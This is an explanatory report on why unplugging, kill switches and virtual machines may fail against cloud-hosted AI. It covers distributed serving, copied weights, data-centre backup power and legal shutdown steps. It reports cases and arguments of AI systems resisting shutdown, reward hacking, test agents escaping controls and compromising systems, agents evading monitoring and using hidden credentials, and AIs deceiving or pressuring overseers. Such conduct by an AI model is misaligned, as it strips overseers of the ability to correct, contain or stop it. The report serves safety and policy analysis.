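# Why unplugging, kill switches and virtual machines can fail as safeguards for cloud-based learning systems

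## The three safeguards and the argument against them

People often propose unplugging, kill switches and virtual machines as safeguards against a dangerous artificial intelligence (AI) system. Unplugging means cutting the electricity or network connection of the computers that run the system. A kill switch is any prepared means of stopping a system quickly, and engineers can build one into software, a chip, a network or a building. A virtual machine is a simulated computer that runs on a real one and is meant to isolate the programs inside it from the rest of the real machine.

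Unplugging, kill switches and virtual machines are all sound safeguards for an ordinary computer. Critics argue that they become much less effective once an AI system runs as many copies in the cloud, draws on data from many places, and has been trained with methods that can teach it to work around obstacles. Some researchers answer that it is still easy to cut off a known group of servers, and that doing so might have been enough for the incidents so far.

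### Why the safeguards make sense

A program on a desktop computer runs on one machine, so cutting the power stops it, however sophisticated it is. Factories rely on the same principle. In *What even is an AI kill switch?* (*Scientific American*, September 2026), Hall quotes Mark Nitzberg of the University of California, Berkeley, who describes the factory version as one big switch that turns off every machine. Nitzberg adds that such a switch for AI is still more an aspiration than a reality.

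A kill switch improves on pulling a cable because it is set up in advance, so the operator doesn't have to hunt for the right socket in an emergency. A good switch can also halt one program while the rest of the building keeps working. Lawmakers have taken up the idea. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) cites Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, under which the people who oversee a high-risk system should be able to halt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure. In the United States, a bipartisan bill called the AI Kill Switch Act would require developers of advanced AI to keep the ability to throttle, suspend or shut down their products. Hall reports that the bill was still in committee in mid-September 2026.

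Companies and researchers often have to run code they do not trust, and a virtual machine lets them do so without exposing the real computer. The hypervisor, the software that creates virtual machines and keeps them apart, gives each one a share of the real processor and memory. According to *The AGI Containment Problem* (2016), a paper on how to confine a hypothetical AI with general, human-like abilities, such software can limit a program's network traffic, separate programs that share hardware, and block the low-level access through which a program might alter the machine itself. The paper connects this to "least privilege", an old rule of computer security that a program should have only the access its task requires.

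### What a cloud-based AI system consists of

Modern AI models learn from examples. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that a model passes data through layers of interconnected nodes, and that training adjusts the strength of the connections to improve the results. Each strength is a number called a weight, and the file of model weights holds what a trained model has learned. Anyone with the file and enough hardware can run the model, and copying the file leaves the original unchanged.

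An instance is one running copy of a model. A company can start many instances from the same weights and end any of them without deleting the weights, just as closing a document leaves the saved file on the disk. Unplugging a machine ends the instances running on it, but copies of the weights saved elsewhere survive.

Most people use powerful models through a cloud service, which provides computing and storage that customers rent or share across many machines, often in several data centres. Customers rarely know which machine is doing their work. Software assigns each job to a machine with room for it and can send the job elsewhere if that machine fails. Cloud engineers therefore routinely plan for servers to stop suddenly, as they would if someone unplugged them.

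A model that only answers questions can do little directly. An agent is a model that developers have set up to take actions with tools, such as running code, over many steps. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists creating files, acting on the web and delegating tasks to other agents as examples of what agents do with little or no human oversight. Much of this requires credentials, which are the passwords, keys or tokens that give access to a computer system. Developers often test agents in a sandbox, a restricted environment where a program can act without affecting anything outside. The sandbox is frequently a virtual machine.

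Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error, in which behaviour that earns a reward becomes more frequent. For mathematics and programming, the reward can come from an automatic check that the answer is right or that the code passes its tests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that training objectives often capture only part of what developers intend. For example, code that passes only because the tests are flawed earns the same reward as a proper solution, so training makes that behaviour more common too. Researchers call this reward hacking.

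### The argument in numbered form

The case against relying on the three safeguards combines facts about hardware with claims about training and about people.

1. The system has no single location. It runs as many instances on many machines, often in several data centres.
2. Copies of what it has learned, and of the data it draws on, sit in many places. The loss of one machine destroys neither.
3. Its training can reward getting around obstacles, and a safeguard can be an obstacle to an unfinished task.
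4. People notice the danger too late, or they notice it and hesitate.
5. Therefore, stopping one machine, or walling it off, need not stop the activity.

The claim about location is the least controversial. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) says companies can turn off individual servers, but strong AI systems run across many computers, so there is "no single plug to pull". However, *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) notes that running a model at scale still takes specialised chips, which typically sit in centralised clusters and cost more than most people or organisations can afford. Authorities can intervene at those clusters, but developers are working on ways to run models across many small, independent computers, which could remove that option. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) adds that serving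 a model to users takes far less computing power than training it, so the places that could run a system are smaller, more numerous and less visible than the places that could have produced it.

A developer that controls every copy of a model's weights can shut down every instance and secure the file, but once others have the weights, nobody can be sure of finding every copy. *The Closing Window* (2026) considers a case in which only a limited group receives the weights of a dangerous model. Authorities might stop further spread, but confirming that nobody had made another copy would be extremely difficult. The paper also judges it very likely that such a model could run on an unmonitored cluster, because the files of leading models are relatively small. Open-weight models are released specifically so that anyone can download them, and wide copying is intended.

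The claim about training is the most disputed. If finishing a task earns a reward and an interruption prevents finishing, then behaviour that avoids the interruption can earn more, even if the machine has no fear of death. Theorists often generalise this, arguing that staying in operation helps with almost any goal, so capable systems with very different goals would tend to resist shutdown. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, replies that a system may have several goals at once, and that these could include a respect for human preferences that outweighs staying in operation. Showing that survival serves one goal therefore does not show that it serves the goals taken together. Thorstad accepts that some present models resist shutdown in some experiments, but denies that the experiments show they would do so when the result would be a catastrophe.

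That reply weakens predictions about what advanced systems will probably do, but it doesn't refute the numbered premise, which is only that training *can* reward getting around obstacles. The argument also doesn't depend entirely on that premise, because a system with no tendency to resist anything can still be hard to stop if its instances are scattered and its operators are slow.

Much of the operators' hesitation is rational from their point of view. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the research organisation RAND, told Hall that the incentives do not favour using a kill switch, even where one is trivial to build, because a shutdown disrupts operations and puts the operator at a competitive disadvantage. Nitzberg adds that someone has to decide that a shutdown is warranted, possibly before the facts are known.

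### Three conditions for a successful shutdown

The opposite argument, that one can simply switch a dangerous machine off, has premises of its own. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, an analysis from October 2026 of how AI-related disasters could unfold and what could interrupt them, identify three:

- **Timely identification.** People recognise the dangerous activity while stopping it can still help.
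- **Reach.** The activity is limited to components that people can get at.
- **Safe stopping.** Interrupting those components does not create an even greater hazard.

Unplugging an office computer stops a faulty program that is deleting its files. The user sees the files vanish, the program runs only on that computer, and turning it off harms nobody. Unplugging may not be enough for a cloud-based agent that handles a hospital's orders to its suppliers. The agent's errors may build up for weeks before anyone notices. It may have passed instructions to other companies' software, which will carry them out even if the agent is shut down. Shutting it down may also leave the hospital with no way to order supplies that afternoon.

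Sienicki and Sienicki use such cases to distinguish stopping a component from stopping the process it is part of. Ending an instance prevents further output from it, but does not recall a message that someone has already acted on, and it halts other instances only if they depend on the one that stopped. The difficulties in the numbered argument affect different conditions. Scattered instances and copied weights make reach uncertain. Training that rewards getting around obstacles also threatens reach, and it can delay identification if it also rewards concealment. Slow recognition prevents timely identification, while dependence on the system makes safe stopping harder and gives its owners a reason to wait.

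The two researchers also break the capacity to intervene into six factors: the ability to locate the process, the visibility of its behaviour, the authority to act, the ability to isolate or interrupt the relevant parts, the dependence of important functions on the system, and the availability of an independent fallback. They write this capacity as a function of the six factors but give no formula or scale, so the expression works as a checklist. It does show that redundancy can help or hinder intervention, since a shutdown is safer when an essential service has an independent backup but harder when the dangerous process has spare instances.

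The safeguards depend on the conditions to different degrees. Unplugging and manual kill switches do nothing until a person or monitoring program identifies a reason to use them. A virtual machine restricts a program from the start, before anyone suspects it. But it depends heavily on reach, meaning that every route by which the program could affect the outside must pass through a boundary that people control.

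### Who presses the argument and who answers it

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave an early and much-repeated version of the argument in *Nick Bostrom on artificial intelligence* (Bostrom, 2014), an interview from the year his book *Superintelligence* appeared. He began with systems that have no will and cannot plan, and asked where one would find the off-switch to the entire internet. He then turned to a superintelligent agent, one far more capable than any human, which could foresee an attempt to switch it off and take precautions.

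Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, put more weight on the companies. In their online answer to *Can we just pull the plug?*, they point out that today's AIs run in corporate data centres, whose owners are reluctant to turn off a source of revenue. They also argue that a smarter-than-human AI would hide its plans until it could run somewhere else, so its operators would learn of the escape only afterwards. Druzin and colleagues, who are legal scholars, add that a system built into power grids or finance might be too costly to shut down. They accept that people may well succeed in disabling a runaway AI, but argue for regulation because nobody can guarantee it.

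Much of this concerns machines more capable than any that exist, and Thorstad's objection applies to the assumption that such machines would resist. But escape from a restricted environment is no longer only hypothetical. In 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got past their intended controls and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Axios describes the incident as the reason for OpenAI's new emergency procedures.

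Vermeer told Hall that a local cut-off switch is "probably technically trivial", because "you literally unplug a cable". Vermeer thinks that local measures could have been enough for the incidents seen up to September 2026, but calls shutting a system off globally almost impossible. The disagreement with Bostrom is therefore smaller than it sounds, since Vermeer is talking about servers that a company owns and can find, while Bostrom is talking about a system that has already escaped. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) likewise describes shutting down AI systems that remain inside data centres as relatively straightforward, but says that many copies on home computers, or on a hidden network of hijacked machines, would be a far worse problem.

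Electricity could matter a good deal in a situation between these two. Colgan and colleagues examine loss of control, in which human oversight no longer adequately constrains an AI system. They say people would most want to cut the power when a moderately capable system runs on identifiable hardware and its developer can no longer stop it through software. Even then, backup power could keep the machines going. They also conclude that pulling the plug would be unlikely to work if the system could re-establish itself elsewhere faster than people could detect it and order a shutdown.

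### Useless, or insufficient alone

"You can't just unplug it" can mean that unplugging, kill switches and virtual machines are useless against a dangerous AI, or only that none of them is sufficient alone. The numbered argument supports only the second claim, because its conclusion is that stopping one machine *need not* stop the activity. To show that the safeguards are useless, a critic would have to establish that a dangerous system will always have a working copy out of reach, or a way out of its virtual machine, before anyone acts. Yudkowsky and Soares believe something close to this about a smarter-than-human AI, but nobody has shown it for the systems that companies run today.

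The more technical sources mostly defend the modest claim that these safeguards can fail. *The AGI Containment Problem* calls virtual machines a significant improvement over not using them, but notes that they have historically had bugs. Sienicki and Sienicki describe switching off a model on known infrastructure as practical and effective in many settings, and say the difficulty arises when activity extends beyond the model or the machine.

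People who confuse the two claims can trust the safeguards too little or too much. An engineer who thinks they are useless may leave out a cheap measure that would have stopped an ordinary failure. A politician who hears that a cable is easy to pull may consider the problem solved; Axios quotes President Donald Trump as saying "we always have something to stop them". Sienicki and Sienicki consider a shutdown mechanism most useful as part of a wider plan that settles in advance what needs to stop, who can authorise it, how the connected systems will respond and which services must continue by other means.

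## How a cloud-based system is spread over copies and data

An operator planning a shutdown has to know what there is to stop. A single answer from a cloud-hosted model can involve machines in several buildings, even though the user sees only one chat window. Much of the data the answer depends on stays in storage after those machines are turned off.

### The path of a request

The Chinese technology group Alibaba runs about 100 models on shared infrastructure for its shopping, delivery and mapping businesses. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RTP-LLM*, describe the software that does this. Suppose a customer asks a shopping agent where a parcel has got to. In a service built like Alibaba's, the request travels roughly as follows:

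1. A frontend, the part of the service that deals with the customer's app, receives the question and splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words.
2. A load balancer chooses an instance to do the work. It compares how busy the instances are and whether any of them already holds calculations for the same opening text.
3. The chosen instance processes the whole question in one go and then produces its output one token at a time. Different groups of machines can handle these two stages.
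4. If the output is a call to a tool, such as a search of the delivery database, software around the model runs the search and adds the result to the text. The longer text then goes through steps 2 and 3 again, possibly on another instance.
5. The frontend turns the final tokens back into words and sends them to the customer as they arrive.

The machines can be far apart. *Geographic cross-Region inference*, a documentation page from the cloud provider Amazon Web Services (AWS), gives an example in which a request made in Virginia can run there, in Ohio or in Oregon, depending on traffic and demand. With another setting, AWS can send the request to any of its supported commercial regions.

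One model can also run on several companies' infrastructure at once. *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published by the AI developer Anthropic in September 2025, explains that users reach the company's Claude models through Anthropic's own service, Amazon's or Google's, and that the models run on three families of chip. The models are too large for a single chip, so Anthropic splits each one across tens of chips or more. A single instance is quite fragile because it needs all its chips, but the service as a whole is hard to interrupt.

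### Where the parts are kept

The loss of an instance affects the parts of a system very differently.

| Part | Where it usually is | After one instance stops |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | A file in storage, and a working copy in the memory of every running instance | The file and the other working copies remain |
| Conversation in progress | The instance's own memory, sometimes with a copy elsewhere | Unfinished work may be lost, but another instance can recalculate it from the text |
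| User data | Databases and file storage | Remains |
| Agent memory | Notes and records in files or a database | Remains, and a new instance can read it |
| Backups | Older versions and duplicates, often at other sites | Remain |

A model's weights do not normally change while it answers questions, so an agent that works on a task for days needs to keep notes outside the model on what it has done. A new instance can read those notes and continue the task. To end the task, an operator therefore has to deal with the saved notes and whatever program starts new instances, as well as the running instance.

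Cloud storage rarely loses data. According to AWS's *Data protection in Amazon S3*, the company's standard storage service keeps every file on several devices in at least three "Availability Zones". Each zone is one or more data centres with their own power and networking, and is many kilometres from the next, but no more than 100. AWS designs the service to survive the loss of a whole zone and to give each file a 99.999999999% chance of surviving a year. At that rate, a customer with ten million files would lose one every 10,000 years on average.

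Customers can add further protection by turning on versioning, which keeps every earlier version of a file so that they can recover from an accidental deletion. AWS's *Resilience in Amazon S3* describes another option, which automatically copies files to more distant regions.

User data can end up in more places than the user chose. When AWS sends a request from one region to another, it stores the customer's data only in the original region by default, although the question and answer may leave that region. AWS's documentation for its separate European cloud adds an exception. When AWS keeps data there to detect abuse, it stores the question and answer in the region that processed the request.

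Cloud services can keep older versions of files and duplicates in other regions to protect customers from fires, floods and their own mistakes. Withdrawing a dangerous model can then take many deletions instead of one, because its weights may exist as a current file, older versions, duplicates in another region and working copies in memory. The account's owner can look up most of these copies, but an outsider who seizes one building cannot.

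### Automatic replacement

Kubernetes, a widely used program for running software on groups of machines, automatically replaces copies that fail. If the operator sets the number of copies to ten and one fails, Kubernetes starts another and meanwhile directs traffic only to the healthy ones.

Alibaba also protects against larger failures by placing instances of the same service in several clusters and at several sites. If one instance fails, others can handle later requests. Guo and colleagues tracked one of the company's services for about 80 days while engineers repeatedly updated it. On nearly all days in the later part of that period, fewer than one request in 10,000 failed.

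Every request passes through a load balancer. *SkyWalker* (2025) presents a system with several of them, so that it does not depend on any single one. A controller regularly checks that each load balancer is working. When one fails, the controller hands its instances to the nearest working load balancer, which may be in another region, and returns them once the failed one recovers.

Language models are harder to replace mid-task than ordinary web services. Noor, Rafee and colleagues (2026) explain in *LLMs in Cloud* that a long conversation can fill tens of gigabytes of a chip's memory with intermediate results, which a sudden failure can destroy. Starting an instance from nothing takes tens of seconds to minutes, largely because the machine must load the weights. *Towards Resiliency in Large Language Model Serving with KevlarFlow* (2026) proposes a "self-healing fabric" that continuously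 copies the intermediate results to other machines and reroutes traffic when hardware fails.

So cutting the power to one server in such a service will often achieve very little, and the service may be back at full strength within minutes. This doesn't involve the AI model, and the same thing would happen with a weather website.

Automatic replacement is much less of an obstacle to the people who run the service, because they set the number of copies the software maintains. If an operator sets it to zero, the same software removes the copies and does not replace them. Guo and colleagues also recommend that operators keep a way to redirect traffic by hand, so they can intervene before anyone has fully diagnosed a fault. A shutdown's success therefore depends less on the number of machines than on whether the person ordering it controls the software that manages them.

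Several companies may each control part of a cloud-based system. One fault described in Anthropic's postmortem sent some requests to the wrong type of server. Anthropic deployed a fix on 4 September, finished rolling it out on its own service and Google's on 16 September, and was still rolling it out on Amazon's when it published the postmortem. The rollout shows that a single decision by the developer can take effect at different times in different places. It is a poor guide to how fast Anthropic could stop a model in an emergency, because it was a routine repair that needed careful testing.

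### Why smaller sites can run a model

Training a leading model takes thousands of chips working together for weeks or months. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight for each token of text, and the finished model uses about two per weight for each token it produces. Training on one token therefore takes about as much arithmetic as producing three. Training a model on 15 trillion tokens takes about as much arithmetic as the model would need to write 45 trillion tokens, or 45 billion answers of a thousand tokens each.

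Alibaba's service processes hundreds of trillions of tokens a day across all its models, counting both questions and answers. This work divides easily into separate pieces because one customer's answer does not depend on another's. Each running copy of a finished model can therefore work alone, unlike the chips in a training run, which have to keep exchanging results.

The smallest useful site is therefore one that can hold a single copy. For example, a model with 400 billion weights, each stored in one byte, would take up 400 gigabytes. A single server with eight 80-gigabyte chips could hold it and still have room for conversations. This is why, as Colgan and colleagues point out, the places able to run a system are smaller and less visible than the places able to produce it. However, a small site can serve only a few users or agents at a time.

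### Open weights cannot be recalled

After a developer releases a model's weights to the public, it can take down the download page or change the licence, but it cannot delete the copies other people have downloaded. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* therefore suggests that authorities could prevent the training of dangerous models.

For example, Alibaba's infrastructure runs DeepSeek-V4, GLM-5.2 and MiniMax-M3, which other Chinese companies developed and released. If one of those developers shut down all its own servers, Alibaba's copies would keep working.

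Becoming a large provider takes more than having the file. Guo and colleagues stress that a released model still needs a good deal of engineering before it can serve customers reliably. Alibaba's engineers changed nearly 25,000 lines of code to get DeepSeek-V4 working on their system, but only 461 for GLM-5.2, which resembled a model they already supported. Running one copy for private use takes far less work.

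Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reported in May 2026 that the most capable open-weight models had trailed the most capable closed ones by an average of four months since January. A developer can withdraw a closed model, but the model's new abilities may soon appear in open-weight models that nobody can withdraw.

A developer can lose control of even private weights by agreement. Colgan and colleagues imagine a developer that licenses its model to a medium-sized firm, which trains it further and runs it on rented machines. The contract restricts what the firm may build and sell, but gives the developer no power to stop the firm's version. Colgan and colleagues also say there are signs that some agents can quickly move themselves to almost any device.

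### The odds of stopping every copy

Suppose that *m* places each hold a copy of the system, and that the authorities find and stop any given copy with probability 0.95. These figures are illustrative, and no study has measured them. If success in one place is independent of success in the others, the probability of stopping every copy is 0.95^*m*, which falls as *m* grows.

If the authorities have a 95% chance of success in each place, independently of the others, their chance of succeeding in every place is about 36% for 20 places and 8% for 50, so they will probably fail in at least one. To have a 95% chance of succeeding in all 50, they would need about a 99.9% chance in each.

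Independence is a strong assumption and often wrong for a commercial service. The 0.95 is the probability of both finding a copy and stopping it. A cloud company's central records list its machines and files, which makes copies much easier to find. If a single owner runs every copy, the people at each site are likely to obey the same order, which makes the copies easier to stop. Suppose these advantages raise the probability for each place from 0.95 to 0.998. The chance of stopping all 50 copies then rises from 0.08 to about 0.90, even if the places are still independent.

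A single owner may also have one command that reaches every copy. The command then tends to succeed or fail everywhere at once, so the number of copies no longer affects the chance of stopping them all. If the command works everywhere 95% of the time and nowhere the rest of the time, the owner has a 95% chance of stopping all the copies, whether there are 20 or 50.

| Places | 0.95 each, independent | 0.998 each, independent | One command that works everywhere or nowhere |
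|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.998 | 0.95 |
| 20 | 0.36 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| 50 | 0.08 | 0.90 | 0.95 |

Dependence between shutdown attempts can also lower the chance of stopping every copy. A raid on one site might warn the people running the others, and every search that relies on the same incomplete record will miss the sites it omits. Open weights have no complete record of copies and no single owner. If 10,000 people have downloaded a model, an independent 99.9% chance of stopping each copy gives only about a 1 in 22,000 chance of stopping them all.

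Stopping most of the copies can still help a lot. An activity that needs thousands of instances will slow down sharply if 49 of the 50 sites close. But if the aim is to make sure that nobody can ever run the model again, every copy of its file has to be destroyed, because anyone who holds one can make more.

### What training leaves behind

Even if an operator stopped every instance and deleted every copy of the weights, some of what the model had learned could survive in other models or in devices that took part in its training.

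Federated learning trains a model across many devices, such as phones. A central server sends each phone a copy of the current model. Each phone trains its copy on the data it holds, then sends back the changed weights but not the data. In the standard method, the server then takes a weighted average. If phone *k* has *n<sub>k</sub>* of the *n* training examples and returns weights *w<sub>k</sub>*, the new model's weights are the sum of (*n<sub>k</sub>*/*n*)*w<sub>k</sub>* over all the phones. The server sends out the new model and the process repeats.

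Shutting down the server stops the training but leaves a recent copy of the model on many of the phones, along with data that could train it further. Removing one phone's contribution is also difficult, because the average has mixed it with everyone else's and later rounds have built on the result. Federated learning suits models small enough for such devices, so it matters less for the most powerful systems. The central server is also an obvious place to intervene during training.

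Distillation, which matters more for large models, means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The student can learn from the teacher's text or learn to match the probabilities the teacher assigns to each possible next token. Developers commonly use distillation to pass abilities from a large model to a smaller one, as *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) notes. Learning from text requires only the teacher's answers, so a student can acquire some of the teacher's abilities even if the teacher's weights are perfectly secure, and it keeps them after the teacher is shut down.

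A student model produced by distillation is only a partial copy of its teacher. It is usually smaller, may be worse at many tasks, and does not automatically receive the teacher's credentials, saved notes or current job. Distillation may preserve a danger that comes from what the model knows how to do, but not one that comes from a particular agent's access to a particular company's systems.

Students can also pick up traits that nobody meant to pass on. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described "subliminal learning", in which a student acquires a trait of its teacher from data that seem unrelated to the trait. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, largely followed the original method. They gave the teacher a standing instruction to love a certain animal, such as cats, and then had it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They kept only the responses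 made up entirely of numbers and separators, which left 10,000 examples. They trained a student on these without showing it the instruction. They then asked the student 50 differently worded questions, 100 times each, and counted how often it named the animal.

In the 2025 experiments, the effect appeared reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, but for only four animals in the smaller open-weight model Qwen2.5-7B. Nief and colleagues found it for several more animals in Qwen. For instance, Qwen named wolves in 8.9% of its answers before the training and in up to 50.4% after training only on numbers.

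The researchers also found that the effect is fragile. They trained their student models with LoRA, a method that saves computing resources by leaving the original weights fixed and training a small addition to them. A setting called the rank limits how complicated the addition can be. The share of answers naming wolves was 1% at rank 2, 50% at rank 32 and 10% at rank 512. The effect disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights. It also depended on the student receiving the same standing instructions in the test as in training. At rank 32, the share fell from 50% to 13% when the researchers left those instructions out.

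Other follow-up work supports parts of both findings. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports the effect in a very small language model, but its strength varied widely with how the researchers trained the teacher. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) says the effect is most consistent when teacher and student come from the same original model, although recent experiments have also passed traits between different models by using questions on many subjects. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* extends the finding to models that handle images as well as text.

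A preference for wolves is very different from a plan to survive a shutdown, and this channel is too sensitive to training settings to be a dependable way for anything to persist. The channel matters in practice when a company withdraws a model because of a dangerous tendency. The company then has to test that model's students themselves, because searching their training data for suspicious content is not enough to clear them.

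Machine unlearning aims to remove unwanted knowledge from the models that have it. The surest method is to retrain the model from scratch without the offending data, which for a large model costs about as much as the first training did. Cheaper methods adjust the existing weights until the model no longer gives the unwanted answers. Deleting the original data from storage does not remove the knowledge from the model, because training has already changed the weights.

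The cheaper methods can hide knowledge without destroying it. A model may stop giving an answer while its weights still contain much of what produced it, and some further training can then bring the answer back. Researchers call this relearning, and *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) aims to make unlearning withstand it. It is also hard to check whether unlearning has worked. A 2025 paper by Chen, Szyller and colleagues, cited in the survey *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026), argues that one proposed test, based on specially calculated inputs, cannot reliably show this. Unlearning also changes only the copy to which someone applies it, so a person who downloaded the weights earlier still has the old version.

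### What known buildings and scarce chips make possible

Sienicki and Sienicki say that distribution does not make a network of AI systems inherently uncontrollable. Boundaries between components, monitoring and shutdown procedures can preserve the ability to intervene if planners judge them against the whole process.

Requests to a cloud service pass through frontends and load balancers, and every machine acts under permissions that some account controls, so an operator can affect many instances at once by intervening in these shared parts. AWS, for example, warns customers that sending requests across regions will not work properly if their own security rules block even one of the regions to which a request might go. Cloud services also depend heavily on connections, and 40.9% of failed requests to the Alibaba service involved a machine that the software could not find or reach, a broken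 connection or a reply that took too long. Spreading a system over many machines helps it survive the loss of any one of them but makes it more dependent on the links and permissions that join them.

Hardware also limits where the largest models can run, because they will not fit on ordinary computers. Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights. Even at half a byte per weight, it would take up 1.4 terabytes, more than 40 times the memory of a top gaming chip. Running many copies at a useful speed takes large numbers of specialised chips. These are mostly in data centres, which have fixed locations, owners and electricity bills.

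Such chips also come from only a few dozen highly advanced factories, according to *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*. The paper rates how ready various forms of oversight are, and finds no technological hurdles to tracking chip shipments or inspecting data centres periodically. It gives its lowest rating to monitoring or restricting consumer computers, which means that not even working prototypes exist. The ratings cover only the technology, and governments would still have to agree to use it.

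This makes the reply strongest for the newest and largest closed models, which few companies hold and few buildings can run. It weakens as a given level of ability becomes cheaper to run. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that a single gaming chip costing less than $2,500 could run models that matched the world's best from 6 to 12 months earlier. It added that the real gap might be somewhat longer, because developers are more likely to tune small open models to particular tests. If that pattern continues, a model with a dangerous level of ability may need scarce chips in known buildings for only a year or two, so any plan that relies on those buildings has to work within that time.

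## Cutting the electricity or the network

Anyone who wants to stop an AI system by cutting the power to its data centre also has to cut off the backup supply. Customers expect the data centre to keep running through storms and grid faults, so its owners install batteries and generators that take over automatically.

### What happens when the grid supply fails

Servers usually draw their power through an uninterruptible power supply, which contains batteries. If the grid voltage drops, an electronic switch moves the servers to battery power in less than a sixtieth of a second. A signal then starts the generators, mostly diesel, which take over before the batteries run down. Shalin Savalia, who designs such systems at AWS, writes in Power Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again* (2026) that the facility meanwhile "keeps computing without dropping a transaction". Some of the newest AI servers also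 contain capacitors that react within milliseconds. *Dark Gigawatts*, an analysis by the infrastructure risk firm Occam Edge, says that each of these systems has to carry the load until a slower one can take over.

A data centre's backup batteries typically last several minutes, and its generators usually start in less than a minute. The diesel on site commonly lasts one to three days, and deliveries can extend that. In the summer of 2025, a fire disabled an electrical substation in Loudoun County, Virginia, which has one of the world's densest clusters of data centres. Gottlieb's *Data Centers and Outages* cites the state's environment agency as saying that the data centres served by the substation used backup power for several days.

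Two larger events show how well the automatic changeover works. On the evening of 10 July 2024, a surge-protection device failed on a high-voltage line in the eastern United States. Automatic equipment kept trying to restore the line, so the voltage dipped six times in 82 seconds, and about 1,500 megawatts of data-centre demand left the grid. Investigators from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the grid, found that the data centres' own equipment had disconnected all of it, and the utility's equipment none. Many data centres count dips in voltage, switch to backup power after three in a minute, and stay there until a person reconnects them. As a result, about 1,260 megawatts stayed off the grid for hours.

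The second event took place in northern Virginia on 22 July 2026, when a cable on another high-voltage line came loose. PJM, which operates the grid in all or parts of 13 states and Washington, DC, reports that about 3,800 megawatts of demand moved to backup power. That is roughly the output of four large nuclear reactors, and was almost 4% of PJM's total demand at the time. The load left the grid in two waves about a minute apart, because the first wave raised the voltage, which triggered the second. *Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026), a presentation to a PJM committee, includes the local utility's finding that the customers returned to the grid within 30 minutes.

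Nobody was trying to stop the computers in either event, and most of the data centres disconnected from a grid that could still have supplied them. The events are good evidence that backup systems can keep a very large amount of computing running through an unplanned interruption. They are weaker evidence that backup systems could do the same in a deliberate, week-long cut, when the authorities could also block fuel deliveries.

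American officials already have emergency procedures for moving data centres off the grid, but these rely on the centres' own backup generators. Hale (2026), in *US Energy Dept tells data centers to use backup generators during heatwave*, describes how the department tried to free up electricity for air conditioning in July 2026. On 2 July, the grid operator PJM warned large customers that they might have to be ready to switch to backup power within 15 minutes. According to ReliabilityFirst, a regional grid reliability body, PJM did not use the measure during that heatwave. Combs (2026), in *Emergency order by US to 'prevent blackouts' could affect data centres*, reports on an October emergency order that also allowed large customers to be directed to backup power. Such orders are meant to leave more electricity for everyone else, and a data centre that obeys one can keep all its computers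 running.

Some data centres barely use the grid. Axios reports that Occam Edge is tracking 12 projects that will get most of their power from on-site plants, with about 10.6 gigawatts of announced capacity between them. When the gas turbines at a much smaller off-grid data centre in Virginia went down for 24 hours, it ran on diesel generators. A utility can't disconnect an off-grid site, so the authorities would have to cut off its fuel.

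### Six steps from detection to disconnection

The 2026 white paper by Colgan and colleagues, published by Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab, puts cutting grid power last in a sequence of six responses to an AI system that has escaped its operators' control, because it is the least precise and most costly. The paper covers only what US authorities could do about buildings where leading American models run.

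| Step | Action | Who acts | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detect and monitor | The developer, or the company using the model | The system conceals its activity, or nobody is watching closely enough |
| 2 | Voluntarily disconnect it from the network and cancel its credentials | The developer or cloud provider | The agent has credentials or accounts that no human knows about |
| 3 | Shut down the model | The developer | Copies are running on machines the developer does not control |
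| 4 | Shut down the facility | The data centre's operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised, and a court order takes time |
| 5 | Force a network disconnection | Internet carriers, exchanges and the data centre's operator | Many private companies have to act, one missed route is a problem, and the legal powers are unsuitable or untested |
| 6 | Disconnect the building from the grid | The utility, grid operator or government | Backup power keeps the building running, or the agent uses computers outside the United States |

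Steps 4 and 6 are easy to confuse because people call both of them "pulling the plug". The data centre's operator can turn off the servers, the backup batteries and the generators. A utility can cut only the outside supply, and doing so starts the backup systems.

There is some evidence for the failures at the top of the table. Colgan and colleagues report signs from testing that agents may be able to get around monitoring, and that agents have obtained and used credentials unknown to their operators. The later steps are largely untested.

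Officials would need to cut power from the grid only if the earlier steps had failed. In their white paper, Colgan and colleagues give four ways this could happen. The developer may be unwilling to act for commercial or legal reasons. The developer may be unable to act. The system may have turned the developer's own credentials and monitoring against it. Or people may take too long to agree that they have lost control. Colgan and colleagues argue that a capable system could cause all four at once by deceiving, persuading or pressuring the people in charge. This is reasoning about what an adversary would do, and no experiment has shown a system doing all four. It also applies only to a system that resists being stopped, and whether a system would resist is the disputed part of the wider argument.

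### Why the law is slow

Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state officials could quickly and legally cut the power to an out-of-control AI system. They identify five ways a shutdown order could fail today, including the difficulty of finding where the agent is running, backup power at the site, and several legal and institutional uncertainties.

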